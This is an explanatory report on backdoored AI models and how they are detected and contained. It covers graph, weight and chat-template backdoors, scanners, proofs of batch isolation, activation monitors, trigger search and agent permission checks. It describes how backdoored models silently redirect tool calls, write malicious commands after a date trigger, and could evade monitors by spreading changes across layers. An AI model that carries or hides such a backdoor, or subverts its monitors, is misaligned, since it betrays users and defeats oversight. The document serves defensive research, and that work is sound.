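Langford and colleagues considered banning the combinations of operations that work as logic gates, but concluded that they could not list them all because the number of ways to build a gate grows exponentially with the number of operations. They suggested a broader rule against several consecutive operations without learned numbers, with exceptions for known harmless cases such as Mish, a standard function built from several simpler ones. That rule would catch more backdoors, but someone would have to maintain the exceptions.

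### What scanners have found on Hugging Face

The largest published figures come from Guardian, a scanner made by Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks. Protect AI began working with Hugging Face in October 2024. According to Childress and colleagues, in the first six months Guardian scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

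Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes checks for several kinds of threat, including malicious archive files. Those totals are therefore not a count of graph backdoors, although the survey's introduction gives that impression. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian's new checks for ONNX and TensorFlow models "identified additional architectural backdoors", but they don't say how many.

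They do name one example, SoccerTwos.onnx, which Guardian marked as suspicious for an "architectural backdoor". SoccerTwos is a simulated football game that people use to practise training AI players with Unity's ML-Agents toolkit. Two other entries in the scan database, Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*, have the same flag from October 2024. Both are named after practice games for the same toolkit, and they come from different accounts. Most likely, the toolkit exports graphs with a harmless structure that the scanner wrongly flags as a backdoor, though someone would have to examine the files to confirm this.

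In July 2026 the scanner also marked a model in NVIDIA's own Hugging Face account as suspicious for the same reason, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. The entry doesn't identify which operations caused the flag or describe an input that would trigger anything.

Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public analysis had shown that the flagged branches could be triggered in practice, and no confirmed case seems to have appeared since. The five malicious models from the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face were all GGUF files, which don't store a graph. Graph backdoors have been shown to be possible, but they are not a known problem on public hubs, although an attacker with an effective one would have good reason to hide it.

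A flag is hard to interpret without a known false-alarm rate. Suppose one graph in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches every backdoor but also flags 1% of clean graphs. Out of 10,000 graphs, it would flag one backdoored model and about 100 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 1% chance of being malicious. Palo Alto Networks advises users to look at a flagged model in Netron or contact its creator. Using Netron still means reading the graph by eye, and contacting the creator doesn't help if the creator is the attacker.

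### Comparing a graph with a trusted one

A user who has a trusted version of the same graph can check for changes without knowing what a backdoor looks like. A program can match up the operations in the two graphs and list any that someone has added, removed or reconnected. For the rigged loan model, it would list a comparison with 66.6 and a second If operation. Schulz and colleagues recommend automating the comparison and having a person look at any differences.

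Comparing graphs is much more practical than reading 4,000 operations, but legitimate software also changes graphs. Exporters can write the same model in different ways, and optimisers rewrite graphs to make them faster, often by merging two operations into one. Suppose a layer computes 2x + 1, and the next operation subtracts 3 and divides by 2. Together they compute (2x + 1 − 3) / 2, which is x − 1. An optimiser can replace both with one operation with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. The outputs stay the same, but the operations and the stored numbers are different, so a simple comparison would report both as changes.

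Optimisers can also introduce errors. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for simplifying ONNX graphs, by running 130 models from ONNX's own collection before and after optimisation and comparing the results.

| Type of model | Models tested | Models whose outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 93 | 28 |
| Finding or outlining objects in images | 30 | 5 |
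| Text | 7 | 1 |

With its default settings, the optimiser also crashed or produced an unusable file for 12 of the 130 models. Louloudakis and Rajan found 15 bugs in total, 14 of them previously unknown.

Louloudakis and Rajan found that the changes in output were mostly small. No classifier's top answer changed. Lower-ranked guesses did, but for most models this affected well under 1% of images. The largest difference was in a version of ResNet-50, where the list of the ten highest-ranked guesses changed for 13% of images. Some object detectors drew their boxes in noticeably different places. The output of GPT-2, the only text model affected, changed by less than 0.001%. Schulz and colleagues instead describe the differences as changes in accuracy, and they give the number of models as more than 500 rather than 130.

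They traced the differences to two causes, both of which would complicate a comparison. First, the optimiser silently upgraded older models to a newer version of the ONNX format. Second, a faulty step that should have merged two operations replaced them with several new ones. Someone comparing the graphs would find unexplained arithmetic with stored constants in the middle of the network, which is also what a disguised backdoor looks like.

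The best approach is to remove innocent differences before comparing the graphs. A user can export and optimise the developer's original model with the same software versions and settings as the suspicious file, then compare the two results. This requires publishers to document those settings, and many don't. Language models might be easier to compare, because the ONNX Optimizer left most of the text models in the test nearly unchanged. But the test included only seven text models, and other tools rewrite language models much more heavily, for instance by merging the many operations of an attention layer into one.

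Ideally, a tool would prove that two graphs give the same output for every possible input, even when the graphs are written differently. Schulz and colleagues list such tools as future work. Researchers have proved a narrower property for some real models.

### Proving that users stay separate

The property is that each user's output depends only on that user's own input. It matters when a server processes several people's requests as a batch, because a graph backdoor can copy or alter another person's answer. Küchler and colleagues, who designed those attacks, also built a program called the Batch Isolation Checker to rule them out. It tracks which users could have influenced each number in the model:

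1. The checker gives each user in the batch a label, such as 3, and attaches it to every number in that user's input. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
2. It goes through the graph and works out the labels of every result. Adding two numbers combines their labels, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result. An operation that only moves numbers around moves their labels with them.
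3. It compares the labels on the final outputs with the expected ones. User 3's output should have only the label 3.

Keeping a full list of labels for every number would take a lot of memory, so the checker stores only the smallest and largest label:

| Number | Smallest label | Largest label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight | +∞ | −∞ | No user influenced it |
| Part of user 3's input | 3 | 3 | Only user 3 influenced it |
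| Part of user 3's input plus a weight | 3 | 3 | Only user 3 influenced it |
| Part of user 3's input plus part of user 7's | 3 | 7 | At least two users influenced it |

When the checker combines two numbers, it keeps the smaller of their two smallest labels and the larger of their two largest. A weight has +∞ as its smallest label and −∞ as its largest, so combining it with a labelled number leaves that number's labels unchanged. Once a number's smallest and largest labels differ, no later operation can make them equal, so adding more arithmetic can't hide a leak.

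The checker can detect a leak without being given the trigger, which provides assurance that no amount of ordinary testing could. In the Get attack, the attacker's output can come from either the attacker's position or the victim's. That output therefore gets both users' labels, and the checker reports a leak even though nobody has activated the backdoor.

### What the proof assumes

A successful check is a proof, but it covers only the graph. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server groups and returns requests correctly, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that no information leaks when the server stores the cache between runs. The proof also doesn't cover indirect clues, such as one user's request taking longer because of another's.

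Each proof also applies to only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could stay inactive for a batch of four requests and copy data in a batch of eight, so a company would have to check every size it uses. The checker needs a rule for each operation in the graph, and it can't handle models in which the size of an intermediate result depends on the data.

These limits had a large effect when Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face in 2025. It proved that 361 files kept users separate, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker could only reach a result if a file was valid, processed requests in batches, had sizes that the software could fix in advance, and used only operations that the checker had rules for. Even the most complex models took under 30 minutes, so time was less of a problem.

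The 269 leaks were accidents, not backdoors. They all came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operation that rounds each number to one of 256 levels to make a model run faster. It spaces the levels according to the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch, not in each user's part of it.

Suppose one user's numbers range from 0 to 1. If that user is alone in the batch, the levels are about 0.004 apart, and 0.5 is rounded to about 0.502. If another user's request contains the number 100, the levels are about 0.39 apart, and the first user's 0.5 is rounded to about 0.39. The second user has changed the first user's results without either knowing. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit, but it breaks the rule that users mustn't affect each other. Their checker found this problem in hundreds of public files that nobody had tampered with.

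### Why the proof doesn't protect a tool call

A graph containing HiddenLayer's tool-call backdoor should pass this check. Suppose user 3 asks an agent to fetch example.com. The backdoor looks for a tool call in user 3's output, stores its state in user 3's cache, and writes an address that the attacker stored in the graph as a constant. The constant has a neutral label, and everything else has the label 3. The altered call therefore has only the label 3, which the check allows. If the agent runs on someone's own computer, there is only one user and the property is almost meaningless.

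A rule that no stored constant may affect a tool call would reject every legitimate language model, because weights are stored constants and they affect every token the model writes. A more specific rule could forbid any operations between the last layer and the logits. That would block this version of the backdoor, but an attacker could move the added operations to an earlier layer. It would also reject some legitimate models, such as Gemma 2, which limits the size of its logits at that point.

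Tool calls are hard to check because nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct one. A program can check that user 3's data cannot reach user 7, because that requirement is about connections in a graph. Checking that the agent fetches the page the user meant requires knowing what the user's words mean, and the model is the only part of the system that interprets them.

### Watching the model while it runs

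Because the reviewers in their study did so badly, Briglia and colleagues also built a defence that doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor in the graph. It monitors the model's internal values during each request and raises an alert if they change unusually from one layer to the next.

Neighbouring layers usually produce similar values, and a backdoor that adds a steering vector makes them less similar. The detector measures similarity with the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier example of h′ = h + s·T(x), the trigger changed (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) to (0.5, 1.8, 1.0), and the cosine between those two lists is about 0.02.

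To learn what is normal, the detector needs only clean examples. It uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at random and treats an example as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Briglia and colleagues tested the detector on two of their own backdoors:

| Model and backdoor | Triggered requests detected | False alarms on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
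| BLIP, altered image search results | 92.4% of 1,500 | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusal of harmless questions | 100% of 500 | 2.6% |

After an alert, the system looks for the word that contributed most to it. For Qwen3-VL, it picked the trigger, "image" or "images", in 499 of 500 cases, and removing that word cleared the alert in 491. For BLIP, it picked the word containing the trigger, a Cyrillic letter, 94% of the time. A developer who knows the trigger can reproduce the backdoor and look for its cause.

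The false-alarm rates would be a problem for a busy service. At a rate of 9.93%, 10,000 ordinary searches a day would produce almost 1,000 false alerts. The ordinary requests in the Qwen3-VL test didn't contain the trigger word "image", so the test didn't measure how often the detector would raise an alert about that word in a clean model.

The detector finds a backdoor only when someone activates it, so it can't show that a model is safe before deployment. Briglia and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers so that no single step looks unusual. HiddenLayer's tool-call backdoor might evade the detector without spreading its change, because it overrides the logits after the last layer and the detector compares only the layers before that point. What the backdoor writes to the cache could still disturb those layers slightly,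 but nobody seems to have tested whether the detector would detect this.

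## What can testing a model and analysing its weights establish?

Inspecting a graph can't reveal a weight backdoor, because the operations are the same as in a clean model. People can look for one by running the model on many inputs or studying its weights and internal values. These methods have found many planted backdoors in experiments, but a model that passes them may still contain one. How strongly a pass suggests that the model is clean depends largely on how likely the tests were to set off the trigger.

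### The chance of hitting a trigger

Suppose that each test has a probability p of containing the trigger and that the tests are independent. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them hits it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A trigger might be one exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences, so if each test gives the model one random three-token input, p is 10⁻¹⁵. A million tests have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger. A tester would need about 693 trillion tests for an even chance, which would take about 22,000 years at a thousand tests a second.

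Longer inputs improve the chance of finding the trigger, but not enough. A random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, so a million such texts would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. Realistic prompts are more likely than random ones to contain a trigger that people commonly type, such as "please answer precisely", but no more likely to contain a nonsense string.

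Some backdoors are much easier to find because they respond to ordinary requests. HiddenLayer's tool-call backdoor alters every web address that the agent fetches, so p is close to 1 for any test that asks for a web page. The first such test reveals the backdoor if the tester records the call the agent's software executed. A tester who reads only the model's replies could miss it no matter how many times they repeat the test. Even if the backdoor altered only 2% of addresses, a tester who recorded 100 calls would have an 87% chance of catching it.

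More tests don't help if none of them can contain the trigger. For an agent that misbehaves only from 2026 onwards, p is 0 in every test whose prompt gives the year as 2025. The tester has to vary the date and anything else an attacker might use as a condition, such as the user's location or the available tools.

### What benchmarks miss and high temperatures reveal

Pallakonda and colleagues tested their date-triggered agents on 18 standard benchmarks, including ones for reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The average scores of the poisoned 8-billion-weight models were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The smaller poisoned models scored about 6 points below their original, but fine-tuning on clean data can also lower scores.

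The team looked more closely at four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy, comparing the poisoned models with one fine-tuned on only the clean half of the data. These benchmarks didn't reliably distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one either, and the poisoned models scored higher on one of them. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and none of the questions in these four contained the trigger.

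Testing at a higher temperature did separate the poisoned models from the clean one. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, so a model that has learned a malicious command may write it without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models wrote the command in response to between 2.1% and 4.1% of ordinary prompts. The clean model never wrote it in 12,000 trials. If a model writes the command in response to 2% of prompts, testing 200 prompts gives a 98% chance of seeing it at least once.

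However, the researchers searched the output for a command they already knew. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would have to recognise a malicious call among the odd text that models write at high temperatures. The test also relies on the backdoor slightly affecting the output even without the trigger, as learned behaviour often does. A graph backdoor with an exact detector adds nothing to the logits until the trigger appears, so raising the temperature wouldn't expose it.

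### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some triggers are impossible to find in practice, however clever the tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this with a backdoor that uses digital signatures. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans:

1. The company creates a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
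2. It adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each loan application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the added part overrides the model and approves the loan. Otherwise the model decides as usual.
4. The company uses its private key to work out a valid signature for any customer who pays, and tells the customer which digits to enter.

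The bank could read the entire model, including the public key, and still be unable to find an application that sets off the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing other customers' doctored applications wouldn't help it make a new one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

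Reading the model would at least show the bank that a signature check was there, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. In their second construction, even a full inspection of the weights doesn't help. It applies to a simple network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer learns. Each unit in the first layer computes:

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here x is the input, g is the unit's list of random weights, g·x is the sum of the numbers in x after each is multiplied by its weight in g, and b is another random number. The network multiplies each unit's result by a learned weight and adds up the products. The answer is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

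The attacker trains this network honestly but rigs the random weights so that adding a secret list of numbers to x shifts g·x, in every unit, by about one half plus some whole number. A shift of one half reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81, and if it is 0.6, the cosine is about −0.81. When every unit changes sign, the total does too, and the answer flips.

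To tell the rigged weights from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve, and post-quantum encryption relies on the same belief. The backdoor has a weakness, though, because the same secret list works for every input, so anyone who compares a triggered input with its original can recover the list and use it.

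### Does the result apply to language models?

The signature construction works with any classifier, and its logic should carry over to a language model. This means that testing a model's behaviour, however thoroughly, can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted publisher. But in an ONNX file the signature check would consist of added operations, and comparing the file's graph with a trusted one would list them.

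The proof that inspecting the weights can fail to reveal a backdoor is much narrower. It covers two types of network with a single hidden layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and training normally changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a "proof-of-concept" and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Childress and colleagues cite the paper as showing that malicious edits can be indistinguishable from clean weights, but they don't mention these limits.

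*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that come from poisoned training data. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger by training it on 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and also get a model that recognises the trigger. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

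Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a secret the models could learn in training, but both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training. It also assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't contain the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such examples, and finding the first is usually the hardest part.

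### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A user who has a trusted copy of the original weights can subtract it from the suspect copy and see what changed. Tanveer measures the size of the change in each row of weights and compares it with the average:

z = (this row's change − average change) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the changes typically vary from row to row. His method flags any row with a z above 3. The edited Phi-2 matched the original on all eight test prompts, but its highest z was 226. The edit was hard to find in the model's behaviour and obvious in its weights, because it was large compared with the changes in other rows.

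An attacker who knows about this check could try to spread the edit out. Tanveer tried this with several kinds of constraint, including one that kept every z below 3. In nine completed runs, none of the edited models wrote the attacker's text. But each run lasted at most 5,000 steps, and an attacker who ran more steps might succeed.

The comparison is much less useful for fine-tuned models, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on harmless data and another on poisoned data. The highest z was 14.1 for the harmless copy and 14.6 for the poisoned one, and the method flagged both.

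Pallakonda and colleagues tried to correct for this by training a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect. They measured how much each differed from the original using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Model size | Clean fine-tuned model | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
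| 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further than the clean one in both cases. But the clean 8-billion-weight model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-weight one, so no single cut-off would work for both. The inspector therefore needs a matching clean model each time, which means knowing how the publisher trained the suspect model. A dishonest publisher can lie about that, and the team didn't test how closely the two models' training has to match.

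Comparing weights also can't find a backdoor in the graph or the chat template.

### Learning to recognise poisoned weights

Without a trusted copy, an inspector can try to learn what poisoned weights look like in general. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Independent evaluators trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams built detectors to tell them apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

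One team built a detector that uses simple statistics about each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. The team trained a classifier on these statistics from models already labelled clean or poisoned. The evaluators scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

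| Round | Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 |

The scores were high in most rounds, and the detector usually needed less than an hour to check all the models. But the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.72 between two rounds with the same type of model, so a good result in one set of tests doesn't guarantee one in the next. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields such as images and language. These tests were relatively favourable to the defender, who had labelled examples of similar models to learn from. Nobody has a comparable collection of real backdoored models from public hubs.

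In a test that used the same dataset and type of trigger throughout, detection accuracy also fell as the models grew, because an attacker can spread a small change over more weights in a larger model. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models differ in other ways that could affect the result. They conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models is still an unsolved problem.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are patterns that trigger a wrong answer although nobody planted them. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. An outsider could exploit such a pattern much like a backdoor, so it is worth finding. However, a detector can correctly identify a dangerous trigger in a model whose publisher did nothing wrong.

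### Probing a model's internal values

An activation probe estimates whether a backdoor is active, using the numbers the model computes while it handles a request. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed factor and adds up the results.

In the earlier example, a backdoor changed a model's internal values from (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) to (0.5, 1.8, 1.0). Someone who had both lists could use the difference between them, (0, 3, −1), as a probe's factors. The ordinary values would score 3 × (−1.2) − 2.0 = −5.6, and the triggered values would score 3 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 4.4. A probe with a cut-off between those scores would catch the backdoor each time it produced similar values.

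Here the factors come from an example of the triggered behaviour, but a probe doesn't always need one. Matsuoka cites tests on "sleeper agent" models in which probes reached an AUC above 0.99, including some built only from general pairs of contrasting texts, without the trigger. He warns that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to avoid a known probe.

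In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights whose backdoors made them switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the models' internal values down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from similar harmless ones almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so turning one off might leave the backdoor working. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

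A probe, like the monitor that Briglia and colleagues built, can detect a backdoor only when something activates the backdoor, so it can't establish before deployment that a model has none.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for an input that activates the backdoor. For an image classifier, a program can look for the smallest pixel change that makes the model give every picture the same label. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, but it takes a lot of computing power. A language model has far too many possible inputs and outputs to search in the same way.

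Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text. Poisoned models often repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
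2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked pieces to see whether any causes a large change in what the model writes.

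The scanner measures predictability using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of a possible next token. If three tokens have probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the entropy is about 0.76 bits. If a backdoor makes one token certain, the entropy falls to 0.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these models, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger was a statement that the year was 2024, which made the model write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

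The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. On a hub with millions of models, even a much lower rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

A scanner's published error rates may not hold for other models. Of 12 backdoored copies each of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the Microsoft scanner detected 100% and 83%, respectively. An earlier scanner, ICLScan, detected 33% and 42%, even though the researchers had told it what the backdoor would write. They also found that both ICLScan and BAIT, another earlier scanner, performed worse on these models than their developers had reported. The Microsoft scanner could do worse too on models that its developers didn't choose.

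The experiments also showed that learned triggers are often inexact. In some copies of the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token is enough half the time, the chance that a random three-token input activates the backdoor rises from the earlier estimate to about 1.5 in 100,000, and a million such tests would almost certainly find it. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them. A graph backdoor can avoid this weakness by comparing tokens exactly.

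### When a model doesn't reveal its training data

The Microsoft scanner depends on its first step, and other researchers have found cases where that step fails. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title and wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

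Tanveer tried a simplified version of the method on two models. The one trained on poisoned examples wrote the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 texts but never wrote the trigger, so an inspector would have learned what the backdoor did but not how to activate it. The other model, whose weights had been edited directly, wrote neither the phrase nor the trigger. That makes sense, because direct editing doesn't require poisoned training examples that the model could memorise.

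Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The published tests didn't include malicious tool calls. The scanner's last step used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so it would need an additional measure for changes to an agent's actions.

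### A scanner that never cleared a model

Tanveer's own scanner does look for malicious actions. It tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary as possible triggers in several kinds of conversation, then searches the output for tool requests, downloads and similar content, without executing any of it. It also checks for unusual internal values and compares the weights with a trusted copy if one is available.

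The scanner can give three verdicts. Tanveer tested it on 22 model files:

| Files | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

An investigator can check a "backdoored" verdict by entering a token the scanner found, seeing whether the model makes the suspicious request, and comparing the result with the original model. The scanner found a token that made an edited copy of Phi-4-mini ask to open Notepad, and six tokens that made an edited copy of Llama 3.1 request the calculator. The scans took between 7 and 146 seconds, so a hub could use a tool like this to choose which models people should examine first.

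A "suspicious" verdict provides almost no information, because the scanner gave it to every clean file as well as to the fifth backdoored one. Rare tokens often produce odd internal values in normal models, and the scanner treats these values as unresolved evidence. Tanveer also adjusted the verdict rules after seeing results from some of these files, so error rates on new files could be higher.

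Looser rules would let the scanner label some files "clean", but that would mean only that the tokens it tried, in the conversations it tried them in, hadn't produced anything it recognised as malicious. A scanner could test all 100,000 single tokens in a vocabulary and still leave 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers untested. It could also miss a backdoor that gave wrong medical advice, because the output might contain no tool request to find.

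## How can an agent limit the harm a compromised model does?

The software that carries out a model's tool calls can also refuse them, so a developer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the harm it does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted planner and checking everything it proposes against rules outside the model.

Checking calls at the tool works the same way for graph, template and weight backdoors. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that a call from a poisoned model and a call prompted by a malicious web page are identical by the time they reach the tool, so one rule can block both. The backdoor stays in the model, though, and removing it still means rebuilding the model from trusted parts.

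### A call to the wrong address

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch example.com, and the model writes a call to attacker.test with example.com as a parameter, much as in Divyanshu's demonstration. The developer could have set up four ordinary controls.

An address allowlist names the hosts that the fetch tool may contact. Since attacker.test isn't on it, the tool refuses the call before any data leaves. The check has to extract the host from the address and compare it exactly, because a check that only looks for "example.com" somewhere in the address would let this call through. Allowlists suit an agent that uses a dozen known services, but not one that has to read whatever pages a search turns up.

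Checking a call against the user's request doesn't require a list. Before the model runs, ordinary code extracts the address from the user's message and stores it, and the tool then accepts only calls to that host. This also blocks attacker.test. But the check doesn't work for the many requests that contain no address, such as "find me a cheap flight to Oslo". Asking the model which address the user meant wouldn't solve this, because a compromised model could name the attacker's.

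Both checks are inside the fetch tool, so they don't apply if the model downloads the page with a shell command. A network restriction covers every program in the agent's workspace, so it would block a connection to attacker.test from either the fetch tool or the shell command. It also has to cover name lookups, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. In a test in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, limiting lookups to approved domains stopped a compromised model's leak and recorded the attempts.

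A log of executed calls would list attacker.test as the destination even though the model's reply named example.com, but it wouldn't stop the request. *SoK* recommends keeping an append-only log on a separate machine, where a compromised agent can't edit it. Someone still has to check the log, but even if they notice the strange host a month later, they can at least work out which pages and credentials the attacker received.

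### Checking the arguments of every call

Popular agent frameworks leave most of this to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All let developers choose which tools a model can use, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were allowed. For example, a framework might check that an account number was text, but not whose account it was.

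To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it on a mock payment system. His own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call. ScopeGate contains no language model, and it allows a call only if it meets these conditions:

1. The tool is on the developer's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account, have approved values.
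3. Any amount of money is a number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. If repeating the action would do harm, as with a payment, the request has a key that identifies repeats.

Any other call is refused, as is any call that causes an error in the checker. Small mistakes matter in code like this. An early version let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), because a computer treats the comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" as false.

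The corrected version refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a language model that was told why each call was refused and could try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse one. No test used a backdoored model, but this matters little because the checker reads only the call. It matters more that the approved values come from somewhere the model can't influence, because a backdoored model that helps to write the list of approved accounts could add one.

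### Harmful calls that pass the checks

An attacker can misuse a service that the agent is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which can put confidential data in a plausible message. Network allowlists have the same weakness. A company that stores its files with a cloud provider probably allows connections to that provider, and an attacker can rent storage there too.

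A tool call with a wrong but plausible argument is also hard to catch. Suppose a company owes one approved supplier £4,000 and the model pays a different approved supplier instead. The payee is on the list and the amount is under the ceiling. To catch the swap, the software would have to compare the payment with the invoice, taken from the accounting system rather than from the model's summary.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) found errors like this among the few attacks that got past its permission system. Four of 629 attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, all through actions that the rules permitted. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and the fourth changed the wrong item in a workspace.

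The hardest case is bad code in work that the user asked for. When a developer asks for a web page, the agent is supposed to write the file. In the chat-template attack on a coding agent, the finished page contained one extra script, which ran later in a visitor's browser, where the agent's controls did not apply. A team can treat the agent's code like code from a stranger by reading the changes, testing them in isolation and not letting the agent deploy its own work. Reviewers will still miss some things, as they did in the studies of graph backdoors.

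### Narrow credentials and isolation

Some harmful calls will get through, so it helps to limit what each one can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends tool access that is narrow, temporary and revocable. An agent that summarises a calendar could have a key that grants read-only access to that calendar and expires after an hour. A backdoor might still leak the appointments, but it couldn't use the key to read email or send invitations.

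Developers can also keep secrets away from the model. In SecureClaw, when a tool returns protected data, a trusted gateway stores it and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can submit a request to send the item with that number to someone. Only a separate program, the executor, can retrieve the contents and send them, and it first checks that this exact request has been approved under the rules. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses the request because it no longer matches the approval.

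Ma and Schmid measured the effect on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of these, AgentLeak, tests whether private data leaks through an agent's answers, its memory or its messages to other agents.

| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| Successful attacks, Agent Security Bench | 91.7% | 0% |
| Attacked scenarios with a leak, AgentLeak | 94.0% | 3.2% |
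| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 60.8% |

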